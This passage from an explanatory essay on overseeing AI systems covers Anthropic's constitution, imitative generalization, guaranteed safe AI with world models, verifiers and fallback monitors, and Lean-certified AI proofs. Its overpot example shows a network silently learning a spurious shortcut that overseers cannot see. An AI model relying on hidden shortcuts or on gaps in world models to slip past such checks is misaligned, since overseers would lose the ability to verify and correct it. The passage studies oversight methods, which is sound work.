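This is close to Clancey's argument about tetracycline, that a doctor who knows the reason for a rule can tell when to break it. But MYCIN applied its written rules directly, whereas Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and the resulting judgment is in the network's weights. An overseer can therefore learn from the document what the company intended, but not how the model will weigh honesty against kindness in a particular conversation.

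Suppose a customer asks a garden shop's chatbot whether she can save a dying fern that belonged to her late mother. An overseer could easily check whether the chatbot followed a rule to always state the plant's chance of recovery. If the instruction is to be honest and caring, two reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether a gentle, vague reply complied.

The legal scholar Yuval Shany nevertheless thought the document's definitions, examples and ranked priorities offered concrete help in interpreting Claude's decisions. He added, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that its transparency could have been more meaningful.

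### Imitative generalization

Neither a rubric nor a constitution gives overseers knowledge that the model has and they lack. Paul Christiano proposed a way to provide it in 2020, and Beth Barnes explained the idea the following year in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The difficulty is that people can train a model only on questions they can answer themselves, and then have to trust its answers to harder ones. The proposed method has three steps:

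1. A network searches for a text that would help people answer the questions whose answers they already know.
2. People use that text to answer new questions.
3. A model learns to imitate their answers.

The search looks for the text *z* with the highest value of

P(z) × P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z) × …

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the text, and each later term is the probability they would give to *y*, the correct answer to a question *x*, after reading the text.

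Suppose the task is to tell from 20 photographs which plants are overwatered, and most of the overwatered ones happen to be in blue pots. One text says that plants in blue pots are overwatered. People rate its plausibility at 0.001, but when they use it they give the correct answers an average probability of 0.95. Another text describes soft yellow leaves and wet soil. Its plausibility is 0.1, and the average probability is 0.9. Each text's score is its plausibility multiplied by the probabilities given to all 20 correct answers, so the text about leaves scores about 34 times higher. An ordinary network might have learned to look at the pots without anyone knowing.

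With 200 photographs, however, the text about pots wins by a factor of about 500, because its small advantage on each photograph adds up. A better text could mention the pots as a coincidence in this set of photographs, but the search would have to find it.

This approach is attractive for oversight because people make the predictions from the text, so the text has to contain what the predictions depend on. When a model predicts and explains separately, its explanation may omit what the prediction depends on.

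The main objection is that a text with everything an advanced model knows would be far too long to read. In one version of the proposal, a network therefore stores the text, and people explore it with the help of other AI systems. They only have to judge whether a change makes the text more or less plausible. But parts that look reasonable separately can be wrong together, as Cyc's assertions about bronze and statues were. Reading 30 million statements, the number in Cyc, would take about 280 person-years at one minute each, and readers could still overlook what was missing.

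Some knowledge may be impossible to write down, though skills that seem impossible to explain can sometimes be taught in writing. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported that novices sexed chicks in photographs about as well as experts after reading a short instruction sheet based on what an experienced chick sorter had pointed out. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised the broader objection that training may find better ways of predicting the world than people can work out, even with AI help. Developers who insisted on a readable text would then have to accept a less capable system.

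Researchers have built small-scale methods related to imitative generalization. In 2022, for instance, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues had one language model propose a sentence describing how two collections of text differ and another test that sentence on examples. Imitative generalization is still a research proposal with serious open questions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues wanted explicit knowledge to support proofs about an AI's safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. Above a certain level of risk or capability, developers would have to supply this evidence themselves, as the builders of other safety-critical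 systems do.

For example, an AI that waters a greenhouse might have the specification that soil moisture must never exceed 80 percent. In the world model, each minute of watering adds at most 3 percentage points and nothing else adds water. If the AI waters only when moisture is below 60 percent, for at most five minutes, and waits for the water to soak in before measuring again, the moisture cannot exceed 75 percent. This holds for every possible sequence of days, which testing alone could not show.

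If the roof leaks, the plants drown even though the proof is valid, because the world model did not include leaks. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs of this kind apply to symbols, and that nobody can model complicated parts of the world, such as biology, accurately enough for the guarantee to apply to them. The specification can also be wrong, since a bog plant might need more than 80 percent.

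Supporters reply that a world model only has to cover the setting in which one AI works, a much smaller task than Cyc's. It can use ranges for uncertain quantities, AI can help write it, and a monitor can switch to a simple backup when measurements depart from the model. These are good answers for a greenhouse or a power grid. But wider ranges make useful proofs harder to find. If leaks might add any amount of water, no watering policy can guarantee 80 percent. For an assistant that talks to millions of people about anything, nobody has a suitable world model or a formal definition of harm.

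Dalrymple was already directing a program on this approach at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency when the paper appeared. The program had about £59 million to develop tools for writing world models and checking proofs. Related but more modest commercial products use solvers to check a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy.

### Proofs without the intuition

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which two computer scientists had posed almost two decades earlier. It concerns formulas in which groups of at most *d* bits each add or subtract an amount when all their bits are 1, and whose total always lies between 0 and 1. One example is

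f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the average squared change in *f* when the bit flips. This is 0.25 for x₄, 0.02 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.01 for x₃. The theorem guarantees that if the total varies by a given amount, at least one bit has an influence above a certain minimum, however many bits there are. So a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

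PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had understood it.

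An overseer can accept such a result without trusting the model, understanding how it works or reasons, or having a rubric for good proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, and they have to trust the checker.

The certificate does not record why the system tried this combination of ideas and abandoned others. Four researchers who studied the proof told PSI that it brings everything together "in a rather magical way". Their exposition helps people follow the argument, but a mathematician could master it without learning how to find the next proof.

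Even following the arguments has become a separate job. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on one of the problems for years and found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take more than 4,800 hours.

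These results suggest that finding proofs will be less of an obstacle to guaranteed safe AI than Dalrymple and colleagues had reason to expect in 2024. They help little with the other two parts, the world model and the safety specification, because Lean cannot detect a leak that nobody put in the world model or determine how wet a plant should be.

Most expert judgments have no certificate of this kind. A program can check whether a dose matches a patient's weight under an accepted formula, but not whether this patient should take the drug. It also can't certify that a brief is persuasive or that a reply to a grieving customer is kind enough, because nobody has a formal statement of what would make those judgments correct. Mathematicians have no such statement either when they decide which conjectures are worth proving.
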